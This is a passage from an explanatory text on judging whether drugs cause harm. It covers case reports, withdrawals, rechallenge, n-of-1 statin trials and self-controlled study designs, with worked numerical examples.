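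Doctors often prescribed DES to women who had bled during pregnancy or miscarried before, so bleeding and earlier miscarriage were possible confounders. Both were associated with the daughters' cancer, but less strongly than DES was. More cases followed, and a study published in 1972 included 91 patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already advised against DES in pregnancy in 1971, when nobody knew how exposure before birth could cause cancer some twenty years later. Herbst and colleagues could only speculate that the drug altered cells in the vagina of the fetus. The National Toxicology Program's *Report on Carcinogens, Fourteenth Edition*, lists DES as a known human carcinogen.

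The eight cases did not show how many exposed daughters would develop the cancer. The National Cancer Institute (1998) reported that researchers who followed 4,500 of them from 1978 to 1992 found three cases, or one in 1,500. So although DES caused most cases of this very rare cancer, very few exposed daughters developed it.

Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors also gave for morning sickness. In November 1961 the Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz warned the manufacturer that he suspected it of causing severe malformations, and the company withdrew it in West Germany the same month. In December *The Lancet* printed a short letter from William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney. He wrote that about 1.5% of babies have congenital abnormalities, but he had recently seen multiple severe ones in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide. He asked whether other readers had seen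 the same. Many of the children had very short or missing limbs, which are normally so rare that doctors elsewhere could recognise the pattern. Researchers did not identify the protein that thalidomide binds to until 2010.

### How often first reports are right

Famous successes are a poor guide to how often such reports are right. Venning assessed 47 anecdotal reports from 1963, 18 years later, in which doctors were apparently the first to suspect a particular reaction. Twenty-eight were convincing from the start, because the patient collapsed immediately after the dose or reacted where the drug was applied, the reaction returned on re-exposure, or it was predictable from the drug's known pharmacology. The other 19 needed verification, which seven had since received and twelve had not.

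On this count, 35 of the 47 reports were correct, or 74%. But Venning searched for later evidence only where a report left reasonable doubt. The 74% therefore depends on accepting the criteria that made the other 28 reports seem convincing, so it can't be used to test those criteria. Later evidence confirmed 37% of the doubtful reports. Seven of the twelve unverified reactions were blood disorders. They may have been false alarms, or real reactions so rare that nobody published another case.

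Case reports are harder to interpret when the illness is common. One of the doubtful reports correctly linked the contraceptive pill to heart attacks. Women also have heart attacks without taking the pill, so more case reports could not have settled the question. Doctors did not generally accept the link until controlled studies confirmed it 13 years after the first report.

A later survey was much less encouraging. In *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, Loke, Price and colleagues (2006) took 63 newly suspected reactions reported in five medical journals in 1997 and looked for follow-up studies up to 2003. Nobody had evaluated 52 of them in any detail, and controlled studies supported only three. Reference works had nevertheless begun to warn about some of the reactions. The Medicines Compendium had added 15, only one of which had been confirmed.

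Loke and colleagues concluded that published case reports are of limited value. Russmann (2006), in *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions do what they are supposed to do*, objected that case reports are meant to raise suspicions early and with little effort, and that expecting proof from them is unreasonable. His objection seems right, though limited. Loke's survey mostly found that suspicions had not been tested, and an untested suspicion may still be true. Venning's much higher figure is also compatible with Loke's, because Venning accepted persuasive reports without requiring further study, while Loke and colleagues counted controlled studies. The lack of follow-up has continued, however. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* followed up 56 newer suspicions and found that none had undergone detailed evaluation in the articles that cited them.

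### Selective reporting and false alarms

A doctor who reports a case has already judged that the drug may have caused the harm, and that judgment can be wrong even in a blinded trial. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* describes a trial of albiglutide, a diabetes drug, in which investigators who didn't know which patients had received the drug attributed five deaths to the treatment, although three of those patients had been taking a placebo.

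Outside trials, publicity also affects which cases doctors report, an effect called notoriety bias. After heavy coverage of a brain infection in multiple sclerosis patients who took natalizumab, doctors probably became more likely to report it, according to *Proportionate and disproportionate reporting of different infectious complications of disease modifying therapy*. *Molecular Initiating Events Associated with Drug-Induced Liver Malignant Tumors* adds that reports are most frequent just after a drug's launch, that they increase after official warnings, and that some come from lawyers.

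Underreporting does not by itself create a false alarm, because doctors who report only one case in ten will also fail to report most of the coincidental ones. A false alarm can arise when people collect cases from a larger population than the one used to calculate the expected number. Suppose that 25,000 people in one region take a harmless drug, and 2.5 million nationwide. About three cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis would then occur nationally by coincidence. If a campaigner finds all three patients and somebody compares them with the 0.03 cases expected in the region, an ordinary number of cases appears to have a probability of only 4.4 in a million.

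The best-known false alarm of this kind began in 1998, when Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a series of twelve children in *The Lancet*. Most had autism, and the parents of eight linked the start of their child's symptoms to the MMR vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Most British children received that vaccine soon after their first birthday, and parents often notice the first signs of autism in the second year of life, so many would have seen the symptoms follow the vaccine by chance. The paper described the children as consecutive referrals to the clinic, which would have limited the researchers' ability to select cases, but that description was false. *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010. By then, a Danish study of more than half a million children had found no higher rate of autism among the vaccinated than among the unvaccinated.

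Bendectin, an American drug for morning sickness, came under suspicion because some women who took it had babies with birth defects. About 3% of all babies have a major birth defect, so if a million pregnant women took a harmless drug, about 30,000 would have an affected baby, and each could supply an accurate case report. Facing many lawsuits, the manufacturer stopped selling Bendectin in 1983. Large studies found no increase in birth defects, and in 2013 the FDA approved a drug with the same two active ingredients.

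### What a withdrawal shows

Drugs have often left the market on no better evidence than case reports. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, looked for the best evidence available before each withdrawal between 1953 and 2013. The best evidence was case reports for 330 of the 462 products (71%), randomised trials for 27 and systematic reviews for six.

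Reliance on case reports has declined. They were the best evidence for 85% of the withdrawn drugs launched in the 1950s, 64% of those from the 1990s and 35% of those from 2000 to 2008. The last figure comes from only 26 products and leaves out any drug from those years still on sale when the study period ended.

These 462 withdrawals do not establish that every drug caused the harm attributed to it. In *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs to which deaths have been attributed*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015) studied 95 drugs withdrawn after deaths and found that 83% of the withdrawals relied on case reports. They think regulators often acted on the precautionary principle, which allows protective measures before cause and effect are fully established. By Hill's lenient standard for restricting morning-sickness drugs, a regulator could reasonably have withdrawn Bendectin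 and still have been wrong about whether it caused birth defects.

Regulators with much the same evidence also reach different decisions. Of the 462 products, 179 were withdrawn in only one country. Sweden withdrew the painkiller metamizole in 1974, allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, while it remained on sale elsewhere. Britain withdrew the diabetes drug troglitazone because of deaths from liver damage, while the United States at the time only required closer monitoring of patients' livers. A poorer country may keep a drug because the alternatives cost more. Companies sometimes give different reasons from regulators. European authorities withdrew the antidepressant nefazodone because it damaged the liver, but its manufacturer said it had stopped selling the drug for commercial reasons.

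Withdrawing a drug can also prevent anyone from finding out whether the suspicion was correct. In 1963 a doctor reported liver damage in two patients who had taken the antidepressant phenoxypropazine. Venning found the report convincing because five chemically related drugs had already been linked to the same damage. But phenoxypropazine was then withdrawn, so nobody could verify the reaction.

In other cases the withdrawal itself provided evidence, because the suspected harm was still being tracked afterward. Asthma deaths in New Zealand fell markedly after the asthma drug fenoterol left the market there. The incidence of eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome, a painful and sometimes fatal disease that studies had linked to the supplement L-tryptophan, also dropped sharply after the United States withdrew the supplement in 1989.

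## Stopping and restarting the suspected cause in one person

Asthma deaths in New Zealand fell after fenoterol, a drug suspected of causing them, left the market. A doctor can try the same thing with one patient by stopping a suspected drug (dechallenge) and sometimes giving it again later (rechallenge). The patient's genes, age and chronic diseases are nearly the same on and off the drug, so they can't easily confound the comparison, but anything that changed between the two periods still can.

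### Why patients recover after stopping a drug

Hammad and colleagues give a recovery after stopping a drug less weight than a recurrence after restarting it, because some illnesses come and go whatever the patient takes. If the doctor also treated the illness on the day she stopped the drug, she can't tell which helped. Stopping several drugs together creates the same problem. *Correlation versus Causation?* examines 226 reports of liver and bile-duct trouble in people who took the painkiller flupirtine. Fifty-nine reports gave no information about other medicines, and in at least 32 of those the patient improved after stopping treatment. These patients may have stopped all their painkillers at once, in which case any of them could have been the cause.

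People also tend to stop a drug when they feel worst and restart it when they feel well. This leads to regression to the mean. As Howard, Wood and Francis (2022) point out in *Why Do I Get Side Effects?*, symptoms at their peak can only improve and absent symptoms can only get worse.

Suppose a woman's legs ache in one week out of four, at random, and her tablets have nothing to do with it. If she stops the tablets in an aching week, there is a 75% chance that the next week will be free of pain. If it is, and she restarts them, there is a 68% chance (1 − 0.75^4) that her legs will ache again within the next four weeks. So about half the time (0.75 × 0.68 ≈ 0.51), the aching will stop after she stops the tablets and return after she restarts them, purely by chance.

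A drug may also have caused the harm even if the patient doesn't recover after stopping it. The antibiotic gentamicin can destroy sensory cells in the inner ear, and because these cells don't grow back, the patient's hearing stays damaged after the last dose.

### What a recurrence adds

Hammad and colleagues rank a positive rechallenge among the strongest evidence of causation in drug safety, provided that the diagnosis is confirmed. Its strength depends on how likely the illness is to return when the drug is restarted if the drug caused it, compared with if something else did. Suppose these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1. A recurrence then multiplies the odds that the drug was responsible by 8 (0.8 ÷ 0.1). If the two explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, the drug's probability of being the cause rises from 50% to 89%. If the illness doesn't return, the odds are instead divided by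 4.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.2), and the probability falls from 50% to 18%.

The smaller probability matters most and is easy to underestimate. The woman with aching legs had a 68% chance of a recurrence even if the tablets were not the cause. In her case the factor is only 0.8 ÷ 0.68, or about 1.2, so her doctor can learn almost nothing from a positive rechallenge.

Girard (1987), in *Conclusiveness of rechallenge in the interpretation of adverse drug reactions*, argued that doctors often accept a rechallenge too readily as proof, and that they should keep its outcome strictly apart from the conclusion about cause. *The Role of the Lymphocyte Transformation Test in Immune-Related Adverse Events* gives an example. Eight cancer patients who had reacted badly to immune checkpoint inhibitors, which treat cancer by releasing the immune system's brakes, took such a drug again, and all eight had another reaction.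 But some of those whose first reaction had been mild now had joint pain, which they hadn't had the first time. The eight reactions suggest an alarming risk from restarting these drugs, but they weren't all recurrences of the original illness.

Sometimes the first exposure hasn't ended when the second begins, a problem called carry-over. *Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus* describes a patient whose depression eased after they stopped taking the drug and worsened again during a second course, when the dose rose from 3 to 7 mg. Semaglutide has a half-life of about a week, and the patient had been off it for only two weeks, so about a quarter of the drug from the first course remained in the body when the second began. The case report therefore treats the second course as supporting evidence, not confirmation.

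A drug that caused the first illness can also fail to cause a second. The patient may have developed a tolerance to it, or may have taken less the second time. *Drug induced pancreatitis*, a review of case reports, found eight patients whose pancreas did not become inflamed again when they resumed the suspected drug. Each had taken a different drug, and other case reports had implicated seven of the eight. Any of these drugs may have caused pancreatitis in other people but not in the patient who resumed it.

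A patient who knows she is taking the suspected tablet again may feel ill because she expects to, which is called the *nocebo effect*. Repeating the test doesn't remove this effect. Three positive rechallenges multiply the odds that the drug is the cause by 8 × 8 × 8, or 512, only if the recurrences would be independent of each other when the drug isn't the cause. If she expects to feel ill every time, the recurrences have a common cause and the calculation is wrong.

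### The risks of giving the drug again

Po and Kendall note in *Causality assessment of adverse effects* that some patients have died after taking penicillin again. Four of eight cancer patients had a severe reaction when they restarted treatment. One of them had serious lung inflammation the first time, developed it again 17 days after restarting, and developed it once more 5 days after a further attempt.

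A doctor therefore needs a reason for a rechallenge beyond finding out whether the drug caused the reaction. *Intentional Rechallenge* (Stanulović, Venegoni and Edwards, 2013) suggests weighing the drug's benefits and risks against those of the best alternative, or of no treatment. The drug may be worth the danger for a cancer patient with few other options, but it seldom is for someone with a headache who can choose another painkiller.

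Many rechallenges are accidental, because patients restart a drug on their own or nobody suspected it the first time. In the 226 flupirtine reports, only 15 patients took the drug again, most of them without medical supervision. The liver trouble returned or worsened in 13 of the 14 whose outcome was known. That proportion is probably too high, since a patient who restarts a drug and feels fine has little reason to report it.

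Recurrences are even rarer in some collections of reports. *Suspected cutaneous adverse drug reactions reported with traditional medicines* analyses reports of skin reactions from Asian countries in the World Health Organization's database. In 1,836 reports (52.1%), the reaction subsided after the patient stopped the medicine, and in ten (0.3%) it came back on re-exposure.

### The n-of-1 trial

If the reaction is unpleasant but not dangerous, a doctor can stop and restart the drug in an *n-of-1 trial*, an experiment in which a single patient takes the drug in some periods and a comparison treatment in others, in random order. *The development of a set of key points to aid clinicians* traces the medical form of the design to Gordon Guyatt and colleagues, who in 1986 described pairs of periods, one with the drug and one with an identical-looking placebo. Neither the patient nor the doctor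 knows which is which.

Because the schedule is random, the patient can't choose to stop the drug when her symptoms are worst and restart it when they are mildest. The placebo gives her the same reason to expect symptoms in both periods. Repeating the periods makes coincidence less likely, and gaps between them let the drug clear from her body. Where a gap would be unsafe or impractical, researchers can instead ignore the data from the first days of each period, as *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research* (De Carvalho, Simões and colleagues, 2025) explains.

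Suppose the patient completes five pairs and feels worse on the drug in every one. If the drug does nothing, she is as likely to feel worse on the placebo as on the drug in each pair, so the probability of this result is (1/2)^5, or 1 in 32. If the drug makes her feel worse in nine pairs out of ten, the probability is 0.9^5, or 0.59. The result therefore multiplies the odds that the drug is responsible by about 19.

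One in 32 is still not very small. If 60 people went through the same trial with a harmless drug, about two of them would get five out of five. Araujo, Julious and Senn (2016), in *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials*, recommend adjusting each patient's estimate towards the average of the others when predicting the drug's effect on that patient. The fewer periods the patient has completed, the more weight the average should get.

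Thirty daily pain scores from one patient contain much less information than thirty unrelated scores, because a patient who aches on Monday is likely to ache on Tuesday. De Carvalho and colleagues cite a review in which 83.8% of medical n-of-1 trials ignored this correlation. Depending on its pattern, ignoring it can hide a real effect or create a false one.

### SAMSON

Statins lower cholesterol and prevent heart attacks, but most people who start taking them later stop, usually because of side effects. Yet blinded trials with more than 80,000 participants had found no more symptoms on statins than on placebo. To help explain this contradiction, the SAMSON trial tested people who were sure that statins made them ill (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021, *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial*).

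The researchers recruited 60 people who had stopped taking statins because of intolerable symptoms, most often muscle aches, that had begun within two weeks of starting. Each received twelve bottles to use in random order, one for each month of a year. Four contained the statin atorvastatin (20 mg a day), four contained identical placebo tablets and four were empty. Every day the participants scored their symptoms in a phone app from 0 (none) to 100 (the worst imaginable). Anyone whose symptoms became intolerable could stop that month's tablets early and start the next bottle on schedule. The lower scores after an early stop would have made the tablets look milder than they were, so the researchers replaced them with estimates of what the scores would have been if the person had continued.

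| Type of month | Mean symptom score (95% confidence interval) | Months stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Statin | 16.3 (13.0 to 19.6) | 46 of 213 |
| Placebo | 15.4 (12.1 to 18.7) | 38 of 221 |
| No tablet | 8.0 (4.7 to 11.3) | Not applicable |

The *nocebo ratio* is the share of the extra symptoms in statin months that also appeared in placebo months:

nocebo ratio = (placebo − no tablet) ÷ (statin − no tablet) = (15.4 − 8.0) ÷ (16.3 − 8.0) ≈ 0.89

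Howard and colleagues give 0.90, presumably because they used unrounded scores. The remaining difference between statin and placebo, 0.9 points on a 100-point scale, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

The participants had been right that the tablets made them ill. Their symptoms were about twice as bad in statin months as in months without tablets, a difference far too large to be a coincidence. But the statin months differed from the months without tablets in two ways, because participants were both taking a tablet and taking atorvastatin. They would have felt much better without the tablets, but almost as bad on the same tablets without the atorvastatin. An ordinary rechallenge with a statin changes both exposures at once, so it can show that taking the tablets causes symptoms but not that the drug does. Separating the two requires a sham comparison, which changes only the suspected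 ingredient.

The months with empty bottles were just as necessary. If the trial had compared only statin and placebo, the similar scores could have meant that the participants ached all the time, or that the statin's effects lingered into the placebo months. Either explanation would have predicted high scores in the empty months too. (The participants did know when a bottle was empty, so some of the difference may lie in how they rated their symptoms and not in how they felt.)

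Doctors often take a sudden onset of symptoms, or quick relief after stopping a drug, as a sign that the drug is to blame. In SAMSON, neither distinguished the statin from the placebo. Symptoms that rose more steeply at the start of a month were no more likely to come from the statin (odds ratio 1.02, where 1 means no connection), and neither were symptoms that fell further after people stopped the tablets (1.01). Symptom scores dropped by more than half within three days on 50% of the occasions when people stopped the statin and 60% of those when they stopped the placebo.

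The researchers had planned to calculate a nocebo ratio for each participant and average the results. They had assumed that everybody would feel clearly worse on statins than on nothing, but some people did not. A participant might score 10 without tablets, 14 on placebo and 10.5 on the statin. Her ratio would be (14 − 10) ÷ (10.5 − 10), or 8. If her statin score were 9.5, one point lower on a scale of 100, the ratio would be −8. The average of the individual ratios was 2.2, with a confidence interval from −62.3 to 66.7, which is too wide to be useful. On the advice of an independent statistician, the researchers instead pooled the scores and calculated a single ratio. They disclosed both figures, and the choice doesn't affect the three mean scores.

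A pooled ratio can't show what happened to any one person. Participant 53, who had seemed unable to tolerate statins before, had almost no symptoms all year. Participant 10 had intense symptoms all year, with or without tablets. Participant 45 felt worse on tablets of either kind. Howard, Wood and Francis think participant 43 may have had a true reaction to the drug.

Eleven people did not complete the year, five of them because of severe symptoms. The five cases don't all suggest the same cause. One person had marked symptoms in both statin months and left before trying a placebo month, so there is no placebo month to compare. Another cut two placebo months short but finished the only statin month. A third had extreme symptoms in the second and third statin months but not in the first. With so few people, the trial could have lost one or two who really were sensitive to atorvastatin.

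Six months after the trial, half of the 60 participants were taking statins again, including ten who had stopped tablets early during the trial. They had all seen their own results and discussed them with a doctor and a nurse.

### StatinWISE

A larger British trial reached a similar result for muscle symptoms. Herrett, Williamson and colleagues (2021), in *Statin treatment and muscle symptoms*, randomised 200 people who had stopped a statin because of muscle symptoms or were thinking of doing so. Each was assigned six two-month periods, three on atorvastatin 20 mg and three on placebo. Participants rated their symptoms from 0 to 10 only in the last week of each period, so that the previous treatment had time to wear off.

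The main analysis included the 151 people who gave scores for at least one statin period and one placebo period. The mean score was 1.68 on the statin and 1.85 on placebo. After adjustment for the number of periods each person completed, the difference was −0.11 in the statin's favour, with a confidence interval from −0.36 to 0.14. An average increase of 0.2 points or more on the statin would therefore be hard to reconcile with the data. Herrett and colleagues concede that two months may have been too short for some participants. Any statin effects that lingered into a placebo period would have made the two treatments look more alike than they are.

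StatinWISE had no periods without tablets, so it can't be used to calculate a nocebo ratio. Participants reported muscle symptoms in about 62% of periods on either treatment, but their average age was 69, and an unknown share of those symptoms was ordinary aching.

Eighty-six of the 200 participants did not finish, a heavier loss than in SAMSON. Eighteen people withdrew because of intolerable muscle symptoms while on the statin, and 13 while on placebo. The confidence interval for the ratio of these risks runs from 0.66 to 2.83, so the trial does not rule out that statins more than double the risk of such withdrawals.

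Of the 113 people who finished and received their results, 17 had an average score at least one point higher on the statin than on placebo. They learned from their results that statins might be contributing to their symptoms, but nine of them still planned to take statins again. Some of the differences in score were probably due to chance. The trial used only eight possible treatment orders, so even the clearest pattern in one person had at least a 1 in 8 probability of arising by chance.

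Neither trial rules out muscle damage from statins, which cause a serious muscle disease in about one in 10,000 people treated each year. Both trials excluded people with signs of dangerous muscle damage and tested only one statin at one dose. SAMSON also excluded anyone whose symptoms took longer than two weeks to appear.

### When the method works

An n-of-1 trial requires a patient whose underlying condition is fairly stable. If she is steadily getting worse, later periods will look worse than earlier ones whatever she takes, though random order within pairs limits the damage. The effect must appear and wear off quickly enough to fit within a period, and the event must be able to happen more than once. (An AI system that restarts from a saved state can meet the last two conditions unusually well.)

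Stopping and restarting a drug can test whether it causes muscle aches that appear within two weeks of taking a tablet. The method could not be used for the cancers that followed DES, because they appeared some twenty years after an exposure that nobody could repeat. It is also unsuitable for permanent deafness, which can't wear off between periods of treatment, and for an allergic reaction that nearly killed the patient, which may wear off completely but be too dangerous to provoke again.

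## Comparing exposed and unexposed times in the same people

A *self-controlled design* is an observational study that compares exposed and unexposed times within the same people. Unlike an n-of-1 trial, it doesn't require a doctor to control when the patient takes the drug, or an event that is safe to provoke. For example, researchers can't safely provoke car crashes, but they can look up when drivers who crashed were on the phone and when they were not.

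Comparing a person's exposed and unexposed times removes every confounder that stays fixed for that person, whether or not anyone knows about it. For example, people who take sleeping pills may be frailer than people who don't, and frail people break more hips. Researchers who compare users with non-users can adjust for frailty only if somebody measured it. If they instead compare a woman's weeks on the pills with her weeks off them, she is about equally frail in both. As with dechallenge, anything that changes between the two times, such as an infection, can still confound the comparison.

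### The case-crossover design

The epidemiologist Malcolm Maclure introduced the *case-crossover design* in 1991, and he and others used it to study heart attack triggers such as exertion and anger. Researchers compare a short period just before the event, the case window, with an earlier period of the same length, the control window, which represents the person's usual habits. If the exposure triggers the event, it should be more common in the case window.

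In a hypothetical study, 20 people had the exposure only in the case window and 8 had it only in the control window. The odds ratio is 20 ÷ 8, or 2.5. Everyone else had the exposure in both windows or in neither, so they don't affect the result. If the exposure made no difference, each of the 28 people would be equally likely to have had it in either window, and the chance that 20 or more had it in the case window would be about 1.8%.

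People differ greatly in how often they have the exposure, but these differences cancel. Call a person's odds of exposure in the control window *o*. If the exposure multiplies the rate of the event by *R*, her odds of exposure in the case window are *R* × *o*. The probabilities of the two informative patterns are then:

- exposed only before the event: *Ro* ÷ [(1 + *Ro*)(1 + *o*)]
- exposed only in the control window: *o* ÷ [(1 + *Ro*)(1 + *o*)]

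Dividing the first by the second leaves *R*. Someone who phones all day has a very different *o* from someone who phones once a week, but the ratio is the same for both.

### Phone calls and collisions

Redelmeier and Tibshirani (1997), in *Association between cellular-telephone calls and motor vehicle collisions*, applied the design to human error. They recruited 699 Toronto drivers who owned a mobile phone and had been in a collision that caused substantial damage but no injuries. They used billing records to compare calls in the ten minutes before the collision with calls in the same ten minutes of the previous day. Of these drivers, 170 had used the phone just before the collision and 37 had used it in the same period the day before, including 13 who had used it in both periods. So 157 drivers had used it only before the collision and 24 only the day before, a ratio of 6.5.

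This comparison could overstate the risk if some of these people did not drive the day before. People who phoned mostly from their cars would have made few calls on a day without driving, so the control window would understate how often they phoned while driving. In a pilot survey of 100 participants, 35% had not driven during the control window. Redelmeier and Tibshirani therefore divided their result by about 1.5 (1 ÷ 0.65), which gave a relative risk of 4.3 (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 6.5). The correction assumes that people made no mobile calls when they weren't driving, so 4.3 is too low if they made some.

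The researchers also tried to contact everyone who had used the phone in either window, and asked whether they had been driving on both days. Of the 145 people they reached, 72 were confident that they had. The relative risk in this group was 7.0 (3.7 to 15.5), so days without driving don't seem to explain the result. But these drivers were recalling an ordinary day more than a year earlier, and some of them were probably mistaken.

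Calls made after the crash could also have distorted the result. About 39% of the drivers phoned the emergency services after colliding, and if the researchers had dated a collision a few minutes too late, such a call would have appeared to come before it. So when their sources disagreed about the time, they used the earliest. The relative risk was similar for collisions with an exact time (4.0) and for the others (4.5).

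Redelmeier and Tibshirani cautioned that they had shown an association, not necessarily a cause. A driver under emotional stress may both phone more and drive worse, and comparing drivers with themselves doesn't remove this problem because stress comes and goes. The timing of the calls is some evidence against long-lasting stress as the explanation. The relative risk was 4.8 for calls in the last five minutes before the collision and only 1.3 for calls more than fifteen minutes before it, whereas a bad mood that lasted all morning should have raised both figures. A sudden upset that made the driver reach for the phone would still fit the data.

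Hands-free phones appeared no safer than hand-held ones (relative risks of 5.9 and 3.9, a difference that could be due to chance). The researchers suggested that phone calls might interfere with drivers' attention rather than their dexterity, but their estimate of the risk doesn't depend on that explanation. If the association is causal, then by the reasoning used for the refinery's cancers, a driver who crashed within ten minutes of a call had roughly a 77% chance (3.3 ÷ 4.3) of having crashed because of the call.

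### The self-controlled case series

The statistician Paddy Farrington introduced the *self-controlled case series* in *Relative incidence estimation from case series for vaccine safety evaluation* (1995). Researchers take a fixed period of each person's life, divide it into exposed and unexposed time, and count the events in each. They need only people who had the event, because they are analysing when events happened rather than who had them.

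Suppose 60 people each had one event in a year of 365 days, 30 of which were exposed. Twelve of the events fell in exposed time and 48 in the rest. The rate ratio is

(12 ÷ 30) ÷ (48 ÷ 335) ≈ 2.8

If the exposure had no effect, only about five of the 60 events would be expected in exposed time (60 × 30 ÷ 365).

To see why personal differences cancel here too, let *b* be a person's daily rate of events when unexposed, and *R* × *b* her rate when exposed. Given that she had exactly one event during the year, the probability that it fell in exposed time is

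30*Rb* ÷ (30*Rb* + 335*b*) = 30*R* ÷ (30*R* + 335)

The baseline *b* cancels out. A person with ten times the usual risk is far more likely to be in the study, but once she is in it, her event is no more likely than anyone else's to fall in exposed time. Setting the probability equal to the observed share, 12 in 60, and solving for *R* gives 2.8 again.

Researchers developed the method because they urgently needed to know whether MMR vaccines containing the Urabe mumps strain raised the rate of meningitis. Whitaker, Farrington and colleagues (2005) recall in *The self-controlled case series method* that the researchers had hospital and laboratory records of children with meningitis but didn't know exactly which population the children came from. Vaccination rates also varied from place to place, so comparing children with one another risked confounding.

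Whitaker and colleagues work through the records of ten Oxford children who developed viral meningitis in their second year. They set the risk window at 15 to 35 days after vaccination, based partly on how long the mumps virus takes to replicate. Nine of the children had a risk window during that year, and five of the ten illnesses fell within one.

Applying the simple formula to those nine children gives a ratio of about 20: (5 ÷ 21) ÷ (4 ÷ 344). But meningitis was much rarer in the second half of the year, and these children's risk windows all fell in the first half. Allowing for age reduces the ratio to about 12. Age is a confounder that changes within each person, so the researchers had to include it in the model. The larger investigation confirmed the association, and the United Kingdom changed the composition of its MMR vaccines.

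The design can also provide evidence against a suspected cause. In 1976 the United States suspended vaccination against swine flu after an unexpected rise in Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves. *Interpretation of vaccine associated neurological adverse events* (Cauchi, Ball and colleagues, 2021) describes a case series covering the influenza seasons from 2010 to 2014. The rate of the syndrome in the 42 days after vaccination was 1.02 times the rate at other times, with a confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.25, so an increase of more than a quarter would be hard to reconcile with the data.

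A ratio alone doesn't tell a patient how large her risk is. Everyone in a case series has had the event, so researchers need outside figures to work out how common it is. According to Cauchi and colleagues, the general view in research on influenza vaccines is that there are one to three extra cases of Guillain-Barré per million vaccinations.

### The conditions for a fair comparison

Both designs work best when the exposure comes and goes. Someone who takes a drug every day of the study has no unexposed time to compare. Bots, Brown and colleagues (2025) explain in *Core Concepts* that long-term use can also bias a case-crossover study upwards. If everyone who starts a drug stays on it, the only people exposed in one window and not the other are those who fell ill soon after starting. They were all exposed in the case window and unexposed in the control window, so the drug looks dangerous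 whatever its real effect.

The event has to begin abruptly, on a recorded date. A car crash qualifies, but depression and cancer usually don't. An AI agent's logs may record the times of an exposure and a failure to the second. The exposure's effect also has to be brief, and researchers often leave a gap between the exposed and unexposed windows to limit carry-over.

A case-crossover study is biased if the exposure is becoming more or less common over time. The control window normally comes before the event, so a drug that is gaining popularity will turn up more often in case windows even if it is harmless. Mobile phones were spreading quickly in the United States in 1995, when new subscribers outnumbered births. If Redelmeier and Tibshirani had chosen a control window a year before each collision, many drivers would not yet have owned a phone. One remedy is to calculate the same odds ratio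 for people who did not have the event, using the same dates, and divide the original odds ratio by it. This works only if the underlying trend in exposure is the same in both groups.

The corresponding danger in a case series is that the event changes the person's later exposure. *Risk of herpes zoster after exposure to varicella* deals with this problem in studying whether contact with chickenpox protects people against shingles. Someone with shingles can give chickenpox to a person around her, who then exposes her to it. Because her shingles came before this contact, it counts as an event in unexposed time, which makes contact with chickenpox look more protective than it is.

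Requena, Logie and colleagues (2015) show how large this error can be in *Do case‐only designs yield consistent results across design and different databases?* They used both designs to study hip and thigh-bone fractures among users of benzodiazepines, sedatives that other research had linked to fractures. In Spanish medical records, the first case series gave a rate ratio of 0.79 (0.72 to 0.86), as if the drugs prevented fractures. But fractures were 6.5 times as frequent in the 30 days before a patient started the drug as in the rest of the patient's unexposed time.

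Benzodiazepines could not have caused fractures that happened before the patient took them, so doctors were evidently prescribing them to people who had just had a fracture. When Requena and colleagues removed the 30 days before treatment from the baseline, the ratio rose to 1.43 in the Spanish records and from 1.21 to 1.37 in the British ones. The case-crossover results, 1.47 in Spain and 1.55 in Britain, did not need this correction because the researchers looked only at exposure before the fracture.

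### A simulation of what goes wrong

Nobody knows the true effect in real patients, so it is hard to tell how far a violated condition has distorted an estimate. Takeuchi, Shinozaki and Matsuyama (2018), in *A comparison of estimators from self-controlled case series*, therefore used simulated patients. For each scenario, they generated 2,000 datasets of 100,000 people over 1,800 days. In the scenarios below, a drug tripled the rate of an acute event for 15 days, so a sound method should estimate a rate ratio of 3.

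| Scenario | Case series | Case-crossover |
|---|---|---|
| Only fixed confounders | 2.99 | 3.04 |
| A 15-day illness makes both drug use and the event five times as likely | 3.32 | 3.35 |
| The same illness, but a fixed trait in half the people makes it five times as dangerous again | 4.32 | 4.37 |
| Drug use rises about sixfold over the study | 3.00 | 3.07 |
| Drug use and events both rise about sixfold | 3.79 | 3.07 |
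| Researchers assume the effect lasts 5 days | 2.89 | 0.99 |
| Researchers assume the effect lasts 25 days | 2.19 | 2.21 |
| Researchers exclude people whose first event came before their first exposure | 5.03 | 3.02 |

Fixed confounders did not bias the estimates by themselves, as the algebra predicts, but they did when they changed the effect of something temporary. In the third scenario, the trait was constant throughout each person's life but made the passing illness more dangerous, and both designs overstated the drug's effect by more than 40%.

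The worst result came from assuming too short an effect in the case-crossover design. The control window then covered days 6 to 10 before the event, and a drug started on those days was still tripling the risk when the event occurred. Both windows contained the same number of dangerous exposures, so a harmful drug appeared to have no effect. The case series was hardly affected, because the misclassified days were a tiny part of its long baseline. Researchers who don't know the mechanism may also not know how long the effect lasts, so they should try several windows. Redelmeier and Tibshirani tried windows of 1, 5 and 15 minutes and got relative risks between 4.3 and 4.8.

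The case-crossover design assumes that drug use has no trend over time. A trend barely affected the estimate here because the two windows were only about two weeks apart, so drug use had little time to rise between them. Requena and colleagues placed control moments up to a year before the fracture, so an equally steep trend would affect their estimate more.

In the last scenario, an analyst drops everyone whose event came before their exposure, out of concern that an event may change later exposure. This removes events only from unexposed time, and it raised the case series estimate from 3 to 5. In the simulation, events never changed later exposure, so the original estimate was correct and the exclusion introduced a large error.

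### How often published studies meet the conditions

Gault, Castañeda-Sanabria and colleagues (2017), in *Self-controlled designs in pharmacoepidemiology involving electronic healthcare databases*, checked 107 drug safety articles published from 2011 to 2014. The conditions they treated as major were that the exposure comes and goes, the event is abrupt, and the event is rare (or, in a case series, rare or recurrent). They called the other conditions minor because researchers can adapt the analysis when one fails.

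| | Case-crossover | Case series |
|---|---|---|
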